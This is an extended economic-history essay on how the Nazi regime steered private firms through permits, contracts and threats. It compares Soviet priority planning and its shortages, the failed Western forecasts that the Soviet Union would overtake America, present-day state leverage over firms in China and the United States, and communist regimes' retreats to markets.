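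A German law of July 1933 let the economics minister force firms into cartels and forbid new plants. The government also sorted industry into 13 groups with many subgroups. It could then pass its orders to a few organizations run by businessmen, who knew their trades better than any ministry.

For goods that were too costly to sell at world prices, the state offered guaranteed contracts. In December 1933 it promised the chemical company IG Farben that, for ten years, the price of its synthetic petrol would cover its costs and a 5 per cent return. Under other contracts, a firm could share possible losses with the state, or run a plant that the state had paid for and owned.

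In 1936 Hitler put Hermann Göring in charge of a Four-Year Plan to prepare for war and reduce Germany's dependence on imports. It set quotas for steel, aluminium, explosives, fuel, synthetic rubber and other goods. But Göring's staff competed with the existing ministries, and Temin writes that nobody checked whether the quotas were consistent with one another. In 1937 steel output fell so far short of what the quotas required that Göring considered abandoning them.

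### What this meant for a firm

In 1937, a proposal to expand the Deckenbach mine in the Ruhr went to the Four-Year Plan. An office there issued a printed form stating the type and amount of steel the mine could buy, with a number showing the steelmaker how urgent the order was. The form carried a warning that anyone who acquired materials for purposes outside the Plan would be guilty of economic sabotage. According to Temin, a manager could be sent to a concentration camp or executed for that.

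A firm could have plenty of money and still be unable to build. In early 1939 the chemical company Degussa wanted new plants for sodium and hydrogen peroxide, two products in which it led the German market. Johannes Eckell, the official responsible for the chemical industry, began refusing it building permits and materials while Germany was still at peace. He did not grant them until 1942, too late to finish either plant before the war ended. Meanwhile he favoured Degussa's competitors, and the company concluded that it had lost its lead in both products.

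The state also found allies inside companies. In 1938 and 1939, spending on new plants threatened to exhaust the reserves of both Degussa and IG Farben, and their chairmen ordered cuts. The cuts fell well short because several division heads had state support to expand their divisions and cared more about expanding than about the company's finances. Hayes calls this "indirect socialization," meaning that the owners kept their shares but lost control of what the company spent.

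### Did the offers or the threats matter more?

*The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (Buchheim and Scherner, 2006) argues that private property remained important under the Nazis. Firms had ample scope to choose what they produced and where they invested. Even for war projects, the state generally respected freedom of contract and offered firms several kinds of contract instead of forcing them. Buchheim and Scherner think this was partly because the regime believed private property made firms more efficient.

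Hayes agrees that the regime preferred offers to force and never built a centrally planned economy. He objects that Buchheim and Scherner leave out the threats behind the offers. In September 1937 Hitler said publicly that if private enterprise did not carry out the Four-Year Plan, "the state will assume full control of business". Buchheim thinks businessmen never took such threats seriously, because nationalization would have hurt the regime more than it helped. Scherner adds that the regime seldom carried out its threats after 1937.

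The regime had already made examples of owners who refused its orders. Hugo Junkers, who owned an aircraft factory, refused and lost his company. Hayes dates the forced sale to 1933, while Temin dates the refusal to 1934 and adds that the state paid compensation. In 1934 the government compelled private companies to fund Brabag, a new firm that made petrol from brown coal.

In 1937, Göring wanted steelmakers to use low-grade German ore, but they objected that it was unprofitable. He took over their ore fields at Salzgitter for a new state company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, and warned the owners that he might prosecute opponents for economic sabotage, after which they stopped resisting. By 1941 the Reichswerke employed more than half a million people. When the regime founded an oil company that year to exploit conquered eastern Europe, the private firms it approached paid their shares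 without resisting, partly because they hoped to profit.

The rarity of later seizures doesn't settle the argument, because we would expect few seizures whether the state respected property or its threats worked. Suppose that obeying an order would cost a steelmaker 4 million marks and that losing its plant would cost 100 million. It will obey if it thinks the chance of seizure for refusing is above 4 per cent. If the seizure of another firm raises its estimate from 1 to 10 per cent, it will obey any order that costs less than 10 million. Once every firm reasons like this, they all obey and the state has no need to seize anything.

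Businessmen's private statements to each other are better evidence. In October 1938 Göring demanded that industry raise its export earnings by a billion marks and threatened to appoint a commissioner with power to seize whole sectors. A memorandum of a meeting of steel and mining executives, apparently written by Ernst Poensgen of the United Steelworks, warned that expropriation "will not be avoidable" if the state found their performance unsatisfactory. Hitler seems to have meant such threats. Mises Wire, the website of a free-market institute, quotes him telling Goebbels in February 1942 that industrialists who refused to follow directives must lose their plants.

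Hayes thinks that executives usually worried less about nationalization than about losing business to a more cooperative competitor. When IG Farben was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibres, the regime helped set up five regional firms to compete with it. In 1940 Farben's executives argued for joining an aluminium project in Norway because the Reichswerke would probably take their place if they declined. Farben expected to profit from synthetic rubber, but Hayes doubts that it would have expanded production so fast, or agreed to build a plant at Auschwitz, if it had not feared losing its monopoly.

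Hayes has the stronger case about large chemical and steel firms, though he allows that Buchheim and Scherner may be right about smaller ones. The German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 45 (Fall 2009)* printed their response and his rejoinder. Schanetzky reports in *Big Steel and World War II* that historians still disagree about how free firms were, and that several recent studies found less coercion than earlier writers had assumed. On either view, the regime redirected industry without a central plan or general nationalization, and if Buchheim and Scherner are right, it did so mostly by paying for what it wanted.

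### Selling companies while tightening control

The Nazi state also sold companies it already owned. The previous government had acquired 97 per cent of Dresdner Bank, 71 per cent of Commerzbank and 38.5 per cent of Deutsche Bank after the banking crash of 1931. The Nazis had sold these holdings by the end of 1937, along with shares in steelworks, shipyards and shipping lines. In *Against the mainstream*, Bel counts at least 595.5 million marks of such sales between April 1934 and March 1938, or 1.37 per cent of the state's tax revenue. That is not far below the 1.79 per cent that fifteen European Union countries raised from privatization between 1997 and 2000.

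Bel concludes that the regime wanted money and the support of business, and was not committed to private ownership on principle. It could sell the banks and still control them because a 1934 law let it supervise them closely, whoever held the shares. The regime sold the largest banks in the country while preparing for war, which suggests that it did not need ownership to control the economy.

### Germany and the Soviet Union compared

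Temin's comparison of the two dictatorships is a rough test of whether a ruler gains as much from control without a plan as from a command economy. The table shows how each dictatorship divided its output between consumption, investment and government services, which include defence.

| Share of output | Germany 1928 | Germany 1937 | Soviet Union 1928 | Soviet Union 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 69% | 56% | 83% | 61% |
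| Investment | 20% | 23% | 10% | 21% |
| Government services | 11% | 20% | 6% | 18% |

By 1937 the German and Soviet economies looked much alike, although only the Soviet Union had abolished private industry. Between 1935 and 1939 Germany produced munitions worth an average of $2.4 billion a year at 1944 prices, compared with $1.6 billion in the Soviet Union and $0.5 billion in Britain. German farmers kept their land, but they could not sell it and had to deliver quotas to marketing boards at fixed prices. Hitler therefore gained a good deal of control over the harvest without collectivization or a famine in Germany.

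The similarity is limited. The Soviet Union was much less industrial in 1928, so it had more industry to build. Germany began its recovery in 1933 with idle factories and millions of unemployed, so it could produce more weapons without cutting consumption. Soviet real wages fell to about 60 per cent of their 1928 level by 1937, while German wages held steady. The figures are also estimates that use different base years for prices.

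The Soviet Union wasn't a good example of planning at the time either. In 1934 its planners calculated material balances for only 105 goods, and firms sent agents to Moscow to barter for what the plan didn't supply. A Western visitor to the planning agency in 1936 and 1937 found a simple list of priorities instead of a coherent system. The comparison therefore shows how much two dictators could take without a good plan, but not how much a good plan would have added.

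German owners under the Nazis could still build up wealth and leave it to their children, so Temin goes too far in concluding that the Nazis were socialists in practice as well as in name. The chance to pass on wealth gave owners a reason to think decades ahead, whereas a Soviet manager typically spent about three years in a post.

### Milder forms of control today

Governments very different from Nazi Germany also influence private firms without planning their output. The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party cell in any firm with at least three party members. Some cells do little more than organize study sessions, but even these give the party a presence inside the company. The Chinese state also buys small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of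 the subsidiary's three board seats.

Chinese regulators can do a firm far more damage than a single director can. In November 2020 they stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in public. In July 2021 the government banned companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit, which destroyed most of that industry. It softened its tone later as the economy slowed, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping met Ma and other entrepreneurs to reassure private business. Despite its power over firms, the government still worried about whether they would invest.

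The United States government has become a shareholder in several companies since 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. In August the government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which came from grants it had already promised the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign two weeks earlier, so outsiders can't easily tell how freely the company accepted the deal.

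The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began when the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

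Hegseth argues that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. The company replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the formal letter did not affect the vast majority of the company's customers. Anthropic has since said that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

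Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and called Hegseth's action "arbitrary and capricious", according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). She also blocked the wider bans. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation.

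In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Whatever the court decides, Anthropic was able to sue the government, win one of its two cases and keep selling its products, whereas the German steelmakers of 1937 had no court that could have overruled Göring.

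### What would a better plan add?

A working plan would have helped the Nazis mainly to waste less, for instance by showing in advance that the steel quotas exceeded supply. The regime would still have had to decide whether the army or the air force should go short. It could already make owners comply, and for a ruler in that position, better planning increases output more than it increases power.

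Political control can't be separated completely from output and ownership. More output pays for more soldiers and larger rewards for supporters, and owners who keep their wealth may one day use it to fund the ruler's opponents. But a ruler who mainly wants obedience from firms can get much of it by controlling credit, permits and materials, without planning their production.

AI that could manage individual firms might strengthen the ruler's position more. The Nazis left factories to their owners partly because they needed people who could run them. When the regime appointed Paul Walter as commissar for coal in 1939, he was so incompetent that a rival replaced him within two years. As with the oilfields, the state gains by seizing a firm only if it can earn more by running the firm than it already collects in tax. If officials would run a firm badly, its owner has some reason to doubt that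 the state will seize it, as Buchheim thinks German owners did. If AI managers could run it nearly as well as the owner, the owner would have little to bargain with, and the ruler could replace owners one firm at a time without planning the whole economy.

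## What did Soviet planning deliver, and why was it expected to overtake the United States?

By the early 1930s the Soviet Union had replaced almost all its private owners, and planners in Moscow had to decide where every important material should go. They never had an internally consistent plan. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, mostly took each industry's output from the year before and added a percentage, and party leaders pressed for increases that factories could barely achieve. Something always ran short, so the results depended heavily on which users went without.

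### Following a shortage of steel

In the 1970s the Soviet Union made far more steel than the United States, yet steel shortages held back its 1971–1975 plan, according to *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, Noren's review of the US Central Intelligence Agency's work.

Suppose a plan allots 20 tonnes of steel to a tank factory, 50 to a machine-tool plant and 30 to a refrigerator factory, but the steelworks delivers only 90 of the 100 tonnes. In a market, the three customers would bid up the price until one of them bought less. The Soviet state fixed prices, so a supply official had to choose who got less, using a ranking. *The Changing Soviet Priority Economy* (Hildebrandt and Staugaard, 1991) reproduces one that the supply agency's journal published in 1967. Military production came first, current industrial production second and consumption third. New construction came last, which may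 help explain why the country had so many unfinished buildings. Under this ranking, the tank factory and the machine-tool plant get all their steel, and the refrigerator factory gets 20 tonnes instead of 30.

The refrigerator factory now has motors it can't use and workers with too little to do. Its manager sends out a *tolkach*, or "pusher", to find steel through favours and semi-legal deals. Families wait longer for a refrigerator. Gosplan bases the next plan on what the factory actually made, so part of the shortfall may carry over.

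Hildebrandt and Staugaard, writing for the American research institute RAND, built a small model of this rule. Planned final output in their imaginary economy is 100 units: 50 of consumer goods, 30 of investment goods such as machinery, and 20 of defence. Light industry (which makes consumer goods), heavy industry and defence each use a third of the country's transport and other infrastructure. If infrastructure capacity falls by 10 per cent, their figures give these results under three ways of sharing what is left.

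| | Plan | Defence first, consumers last | Equal cuts for all | Highest total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 20 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Investment | 30 | 34.5 | 27 | 31.5 |
| Consumption | 50 | 32 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 86.5 | 90 | 95.5 |

When consumers come last, light industry bears the whole cut in transport. It loses 30 per cent of the transport it uses, and its output falls by the same proportion. Heavy industry still takes as much of that output as before, so households lose 36 per cent. Investment rises because light industry uses less material from heavy industry. If transport went wherever it supported the most output, defence would bear the cut instead (last column), because a unit of transport supports less output there than in light industry.

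Only 4.5 units of this economy's loss are an unavoidable result of the transport failure. The ranking causes the other 9. But rulers who care about defence and investment get 54.5 units of them, which is more than they planned, so they have little reason to regret the lost refrigerators.

The ranking also harmed the rulers in ways the model leaves out. The arms ministries made many of their own parts and machines to avoid depending on unreliable suppliers. That protected them for a time, but more complex weapons needed a strong civilian technical base, which the ranking had left short of resources. Hildebrandt and Staugaard think the system may eventually have been self-defeating.

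### Who got what

At most a small circle knew how much the Soviet Union spent on defence. The official budget for 1980 implied 2.8 per cent of total output (GNP). Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, compares this with outside estimates of 7.9 to 17.3 per cent, including the CIA's 15.2. The official figure was low because the government recorded weapons purchases and military research as spending on the civilian economy.

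In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, published figures that raised the defence share for 1980 to about 8 per cent. Harrison judged in *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths* that these were probably "better than a half-truth". Others thought them far too low. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reported an estimate of 23 to 25 per cent that year from the Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group for stronger defence. The Committee counted pensions and most military research, which it said other estimates left out. The United States spent about 5 per cent in 1980, so the Soviet burden was heavier on every estimate except the old official one.

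In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet GNP from under 8 per cent to between 11 and 13 per cent. It did so mainly because it had learned that each weapon cost more roubles than it had thought, not because it had found many more weapons. This suggests that even the favoured defence factories were less efficient than they had looked.

Households got what was left. Temin's figures show that consumption's share of output had fallen sharply by 1937, and it never regained its old level. According to Noren, the CIA put total Soviet output in 1976 at 60 per cent of the American level. The Soviet Union had more people, so its output per head was about half the American level. Consumption per head was only about a third, and that estimate was probably too high because it couldn't fully account for queues and lack of choice. Some émigré economists thought Soviet consumers were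 poorer still.

Favoured industries did far better than neglected ones. In 1951 a Soviet blast-furnace worker produced 73 per cent as much as an American one, but a Soviet cotton spinner produced only 15 per cent as much. In 1962, after military spending had begun to grow faster, the government raised meat prices by 30 per cent, put off promised tax cuts and built fewer homes.

Life did improve, though. The planners could supply a familiar product in quantity once the leadership decided it mattered. Soviet statistics recorded 11 refrigerators per hundred families in 1965 and 86 in 1980. Cars were still scarce in 1980, at about ten per hundred families.

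### Whose goals did the plan serve?

Most Western economists assumed that Soviet rulers wanted economic growth. Kontorovich and Wein (2009) argue in *What did the Soviet Rulers Maximise?* that it would have been irrational to pursue growth regardless of what the economy produced, because a growth rate is of no use to a ruler in itself. They argue that the rulers wanted military might, and that this goal explains the system's main features better than growth does.

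*The Preobrazhenskii-Feldman Myth and the Soviet Industrialization* (Kontorovich, 2013) collects the reasons Soviet rulers gave for favouring heavy industry. In 1927 a party congress's first instruction for the first five-year plan was to pay "maximum attention" to industries that would matter in a war. Stalin said in 1933 that without heavy industry the country would have been left unarmed. Many Western histories play this down and credit the emphasis on heavy industry to Marxist growth theorists of the 1920s. Kontorovich answers that any ruler who wants guns knows they require steel. Japan had no such theorists, yet between 1930 and 1936 its output of producer goods rose by 83 per cent and its output of consumer goods by 33 per cent.

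Public statements are weak evidence of motive, since the threat of war is a convenient excuse for low wages. The economic historians Naum Jasny and Maurice Dobb both denied that defence was a main motive at first but accepted that it became more important later. Another historian, Alexander Gerschenkron, suggested that the rulers invested so much partly to keep consumption low, because they feared a comfortable population would be harder to rule.

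I find the military explanation persuasive for Stalin, but less so for his successors, who put arms first but also wanted to avoid unrest at home. The CIA's figures show defence spending falling from 24 per cent of output in 1951 to 14 per cent in 1959. Stalin had exported grain during the famine of 1932. After the bad harvest of 1963, Nikita Khrushchev's government bought 11 million tonnes of wheat and flour abroad so that the population would not bear the whole shortfall. Leonid Brezhnev, who followed Khrushchev, imported grain to feed livestock because he had promised people more meat. These imports are also hard to reconcile with Gerschenkron's suggestion.

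On either account, the rulers decided how much to spend on arms and new factories, and households received the remainder. Harrison reports that Stalin and his closest colleagues apparently spent far more time on the construction and weapons budgets than on the supply plans, which they approved after a cursory look. The CIA's *Soviet Military-Economic Planning* describes a similar division of labour under later leaders. They set the priority of military and civilian claims, asked Gosplan whether the economy could support the generals' requests, and left Gosplan to turn general instructions into orders for industry.

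A better planning system under the same rulers would have served the same priorities. The rulers would not have chosen the option in the last column of the table, where total output is highest, because they didn't want to cut defence to save consumer goods. Consumers might still have welcomed the system's first effect, because they absorbed most shortages and so stood to gain most from a plan with fewer of them. In the example, preventing the transport failure would restore 18 units to households and none to defence.

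That benefit would have lasted only as long as the rulers kept their targets unchanged. Soviet leaders set targets that strained the economy's capacity, partly to force managers to reveal how much they could produce. If a better plan had freed steel, the leaders could have ordered more tanks until steel ran short again. How much consumers gained would have depended on whether the leaders felt they had enough arms and how much they feared discontent, neither of which a computer could have decided for them.

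### The race to overtake America

Khrushchev repeatedly predicted that the Soviet Union would pass the United States in output per head by about 1970, and in 1961 the Communist Party wrote the goal into its programme. American officials took the prediction seriously. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, called Soviet growth the most serious challenge the United States had faced in peacetime (Trachtenberg 2018, *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*). He told Congress in 1959 that Soviet industry would probably grow by 8 or 9 per cent a year over the next decade. In a televised debate in 1960, John F. Kennedy said that Soviet output was 44 per cent of America's and that he did not want it to reach 60, 70 or 90 per cent.

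Students read much the same thing in Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, the best known in America. In the 1961 edition, he put Soviet output at about half the American level and growing faster. Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) reports that he expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. By the 1980 edition, he had moved those dates to 2002 and 2012.

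The arithmetic behind such a forecast is short. If Soviet output is a fraction *r* of American output, and the two economies grow at yearly rates *g* and *h*, the Soviet Union draws level after

ln(1/*r*) / ln[(1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)] years.

Starting at half the size of the American economy in 1960, the Soviet economy would catch up in 24 years, in 1984, if it grew by 6 per cent a year and the American economy by 3. With Soviet growth of 5 per cent, it would take 36 years, until 1996. These assumed growth rates give dates very close to Samuelson's.

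The forecasts also implied that Soviet output would be between 67 and 77 per cent of the American level by 1975. The CIA estimated it at 58 per cent for that year and 55 per cent for 1983. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it peaked at only about 45 per cent, also around 1975.

Growth had slowed long before then. In January 1964 the CIA announced that the Soviet economy had grown by less than 2.5 per cent in 1962 and 1963, partly because of bad harvests, and President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to tell America's European allies. *USSR* (1987), a CIA report on trends in Soviet output, puts growth at over 4 per cent a year from 1960 to 1975 and just over 2 per cent from 1975 to 1986.

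Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that textbooks from 1960 to 1980 taught that the Soviet economy was growing faster than the American one, yet left the ratio between the two unchanged. Twenty years of faster growth would have changed that ratio. Anyone who compared an old edition with a new one could have seen that the Soviet Union had not gained the ground the old one predicted. As late as 1989, Samuelson's textbook said that a command economy "can function and even thrive" (quoted in Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*).

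### Why the forecasts failed

The Soviet Union had grown fast partly by moving peasants into factories, rebuilding after the war and copying machines already invented abroad, each of which it could do only once. It also invested heavily, and many economists expected this to continue because the state could set the level of investment without depending on how much households chose to save. Abram Bergson of Harvard, the leading American specialist, was cautiously optimistic in 1961 for this reason, but within a few years he saw the problem with this reasoning.

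A simple rule of thumb, of the kind CIA analysts used, shows what troubled him. Suppose that 1 per cent more labour raises output by 0.75 per cent and 1 per cent more capital raises it by 0.25 per cent. With labour growing by 1.5 per cent a year, capital by 8 per cent and no improvement in methods, output grows by

0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 8 ≈ 3.1 per cent.

To keep capital growing by 8 per cent a year, investment has to grow by 8 per cent too, much faster than output. If investment starts at a quarter of output, it reaches about 40 per cent after ten years and 63 per cent after twenty, leaving very little for consumers. The only way to avoid this is to get more from each worker and machine, and Soviet industry was getting worse at that. Noren cites a CIA study in which the combined productivity of labour and capital in industry rose by nearly 5 per cent a year from 1954 to 1960, but by only about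 2 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963.

The CIA at first blamed the slowdown on military spending. Its analysts had dropped that explanation by 1970, because the share of output going to investment had risen throughout the 1960s. Each ruble invested was adding less to output than before.

Some economists think the forecasters were at least reasonable. Brad DeLong explains their reasoning in an argument that Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* quotes and disputes. The forecasters knew that central planning was inefficient, but they saw no strong tendency for the proportional gap in efficiency to change. On that assumption, a country that accumulates capital faster should catch up, even if it wastes some of it. But a system that is poor at innovation falls further behind with each new technology. The efficiency gap was growing, so forecasters who assumed it was constant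 were bound to be too optimistic.

The choice of prices caused a different kind of problem. Suppose the Soviet Union makes 10 tanks and 10 refrigerators, while the United States makes 10 tanks and 40 refrigerators. If a tank costs the same as a refrigerator in Soviet prices, Soviet output is 20 against 50, or 40 per cent of the American level. If a tank costs as much as four refrigerators in American prices, the same goods come to 50 against 80, or 63 per cent. Both answers are correct. For 1955 the CIA got 27 per cent in roubles and 53 per cent in dollars, and usually quoted an average of 38. If Soviet output grew by 6 per cent a year and American output by 3 per cent, the Soviet Union would catch up in 46 years starting from the lower figure and in 22 starting from the higher one.

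Soviet factories also charged more for "new" products that were barely better than the old ones, which made official growth look faster than it was. The CIA corrected for much of this, and its estimates of industrial growth were about two percentage points below the official rates. Its comparisons of Soviet and American output were less reliable. According to the CIA, outside economists who reviewed its work for Congress in 1991 criticized the scale it used for these comparisons but had a higher opinion of its reports on Soviet trends.

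Finally, outsiders mostly saw the projects the leadership had prioritised. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first person into space in 1961. In under two years in the mid-1950s, it ploughed up new land in Kazakhstan and Siberia covering an area a quarter larger than all the wheat land in the United States. A 1957 CIA study compared the soil and climate there with Canada's and concluded that yields would average little more than half of what official statements implied. The state could concentrate resources on a single aim faster than any market, but outsiders could not judge from this how well it ran everything else.

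Levy and Peart blame the textbooks' optimism partly on a habit of assuming that economies are efficient. Textbooks commonly draw a curve showing the most guns a country can make for each amount of butter, and place the country on the curve. A country there that chooses more guns gets less butter. In the RAND model, the priority economy is well inside its curve because some workers are idle and some factories are half-used.

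### Who doubted it at the time

Jasny, who had left Russia after the revolution, spent years arguing that official Soviet statistics were inflated. The American economist G. Warren Nutter compared Soviet industries with American ones at a similar stage of development, which made Soviet growth look much less exceptional. The CIA's own analysts judged the plan Khrushchev announced in 1958 to be infeasible. They also judged that the Soviet Union would not overtake the United States even if it met the plan's targets. Dulles nevertheless told Congress that the Soviet Union could meet most of them.

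In 1990 and 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the CIA of missing the country's decline and overstating the size of its economy threefold. Trachtenberg thinks the charge is mostly wrong. By 1966 a CIA economist could describe the slowdown as a well-known story, and Bergson called it a very familiar fact. Trachtenberg grants that the estimates of size were probably too high, but finds little evidence that they were three times too high. By the mid-1960s, experts had largely stopped expecting the Soviet Union to overtake the United States, well before textbooks stopped predicting it.

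### Did other countries copy it?

Dai's argument that competition would force states to centralize has never been properly tested, but this episode comes close. For several years American leaders believed that a centrally planned rival was growing much faster than the United States, and that their country's survival might depend on keeping up. If that belief had been enough to force centralization, the United States would have moved towards a command economy.

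The United States tried to make its existing economy grow faster. Kennedy's government spent somewhat more and encouraged investment. Growth averaged 5.7 per cent a year in the four years after he took office, compared with 2.8 per cent in President Eisenhower's second term, though Kennedy's policies were only part of the reason. The government also put public money into science and the space race, and paid private companies to do much of the work. The American economy was still about twice as large as the Soviet one, and a government that tried to seize it would have faced opposition from voters, courts and owners.

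Western Europe had even less reason to copy Soviet planning. West Germany's market economy grew by about 8 per cent a year in the 1950s. France had a planning commission from 1946, and Britain published a National Plan in 1965, but both relied mainly on persuasion and public investment and did not tell most private firms what to make. A currency crisis ended the British plan after barely a year. Noren cites a CIA comparison in which Japan overtook Soviet living standards after 1960, while France, West Germany and Italy increased their lead.

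Poorer countries found the Soviet example more attractive. Turkey adopted a five-year industrial plan in 1934 with Soviet credit and advice. China's communists modelled their first plan, for 1953 to 1957, closely on Stalin's. India's second plan, which began in 1956, put heavy industry first. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis justified this with a growth model much like one a Gosplan economist had published in 1928. Soviet engineers helped build one of India's new steelworks. Egypt launched a five-year plan in 1960 and nationalized most large industry the following year.

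These governments were impressed by how quickly a backward country had industrialized, but they had other reasons to copy it too. China's leaders were already communists. India and Egypt had recently freed themselves from British control and distrusted foreign companies. Moscow also offered money and supported governments that nationalized Western property, and by 1961 it had gained influence in the economies of Egypt, India, Afghanistan, Indonesia and Cuba. Most of Eastern Europe had adopted Soviet planning under Soviet occupation or pressure, so that hardly counts as imitation. India copied only part of the system, leaving farms and many factories in private hands but controlling the factories through licences.

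The apparent success of planning did help it spread, but mainly to countries that wanted to catch up, and hardly at all to the Soviet Union's strongest rivals. This counts against the idea that states must copy any rival that seems to be growing faster. It counts less against Dai's full argument, because the threat was distant and faded before anyone had to choose between markets and defeat. In 1961, Khrushchev's target date for overtaking the United States was nine years away and Samuelson's earliest date was 23 years away, and by the mid-1960s the fear of being overtaken had faded. If a rival's AI-run economy had already moved ahead and was doubling every few months, states would have much less time to decide whether to copy it.

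Democracies have also accepted central control of the economy when they felt in immediate danger. During the Second World War, American and British officials allotted steel by military priority and rationed consumer goods. The United States dropped most of these controls within about two years of victory, but Britain rationed food until 1954.

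## Why did communist regimes turn to markets?

Between 1921 and 1991, several communist governments that already controlled their economies gave up part of that control. They let peasants sell their crops, let factories seek profits and tolerated private traders they had once arrested. No voter or court could have forced them to, so their decisions are the best evidence that lost output deters rulers from controlling the economy, provided that lost output was the reason they gave up control.

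### Five retreats from command

Lenin was the first communist ruler to turn back to markets. During the civil war his government had banned most private trade and sent armed squads to take the peasants' grain. By early 1921 industry was producing less than a third of its pre-war output, peasants in Tambov province were in revolt, and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base mutinied a week before a party congress. The congress replaced grain seizures with a tax, which the government set at a little over half of the previous year's requisition target, and peasants could sell whatever grain they had left. Private traders soon handled about three quarters of retail trade. The state kept the banks, foreign trade and large factories, and the same congress banned factions within the party. The grain harvest rose from 38 million tonnes in the drought year of 1921 to 73 million in 1925, though peace and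 better weather also helped.

Hungary turned to markets without such an emergency. János Kádár, whom Soviet troops had put in power after crushing the uprising of 1956, wanted rising living standards to keep people quiet, but growth had slowed and Hungarian exports couldn't pay for the Western imports he needed. On 1 January 1968 his government stopped giving firms compulsory annual targets. Managers could choose what to make and buy, and some prices moved freely. The state still owned the firms, appointed their managers and decided on large investments. Official growth rose from about 4 per cent a year in the early 1960s to above 6 per cent from 1966 to 1975, but it had begun to pick up before the reform. In 1972 the party put about fifty of the largest firms back under special supervision.

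China turned to markets after its ten-year plan collapsed. According to Naughton's *Bringing the Economy to Life* (2021), Mao's successors had revived a plan built on steel and chemicals, with foreign factories that China would pay for in oil. Their planned purchases grew from $6.5 billion in July 1977 to $80 billion a year later. China's currency reserves covered five and a half days of imports, and in 1978 the oil ministry discovered that it could not raise exports at all. In December 1978 Deng Xiaoping and the veteran planner Chen Yun took charge, and Chen abandoned the plan. The government paid farmers more for their grain and, over the next few years, let families farm their own plots. From 1984 state factories could sell whatever they made beyond a fixed quota at market prices. The party kept its monopoly on power and its control over the appointment of officials and the largest firms,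 and farmland remained collective property. *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (Xu, 2011) reports that annual growth averaged 4.4 per cent before 1978 and 9.5 per cent over the next three decades.

Vietnam's leaders turned to markets in December 1986, when prices were rising by several hundred per cent a year, food was short and the party's long-serving chief, Le Duan, had just died. They legalized private business, invited foreign investors and, in 1988, gave farm households long-term use of land. In 1989 they freed most prices. The party kept political power, ownership of land and the biggest state firms. Vietnam imported rice in 1988 but exported about 1.4 million tonnes in 1989, and its economy grew by about 7.5 per cent a year in the 1990s.

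Mikhail Gorbachev took over a Soviet economy that had been slowing for twenty years, and in 1986 the price of oil, its main export, fell by half. A 1987 law gave factory managers more say over output and wages, and a 1988 law allowed cooperatives, many of which were effectively private firms. But the state still set most prices and ordered most of what factories made. Managers raised wages faster than output, so people had more money to spend while shops had less to sell, and the budget deficit grew to around a tenth of GDP. Output fell slightly in 1990 and by more than a tenth in 1991. Gorbachev had also allowed contested elections, and in 1990 the party gave up its legal monopoly on power, as Hungary's ruling party had done the year before, whereas the Chinese and Vietnamese parties have kept theirs.

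### Who began China's reform?

The Chinese case is the most disputed, because it is unclear whether the rulers chose markets or failed to stop them. The economists Ronald Coase and Ning Wang take the second view in the Cato Institute's *How China Became Capitalist*. In their account, Beijing spent the 1980s trying to rescue state firms by letting them keep some of their profits, while "marginal revolutions" at the edges of the system brought back private farming, rural factories and small urban businesses. Many of the urban traders were young people whom Mao had sent to the countryside and who came home to find no state jobs. They blocked railway lines in protest until the government let them work for themselves. Peasants went back to farming family plots while officials were still trying to strengthen the communes. In September 1980 Beijing permitted this only where people had lost confidence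 in collective farming, but by early 1982 it had made family farming national policy.

The economist Chenggang Xu agrees that no central office designed the changes in property rights, but gives more credit to local officials. In *Institutional Genes* (Xu 2025) and an accompanying chapter, he argues that these officials wanted promotion. The party wanted growth, so it promoted the officials whose regions grew faster than others. Because private ownership worked, many of them tried it while it was still illegal. Regions could run such experiments because Mao had broken up the central ministries. The number of firms that Beijing controlled directly fell from 10,533 in 1965 to 142 in 1970. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, specialized ministries ran whole industries across the country, so one region could hardly try anything alone.

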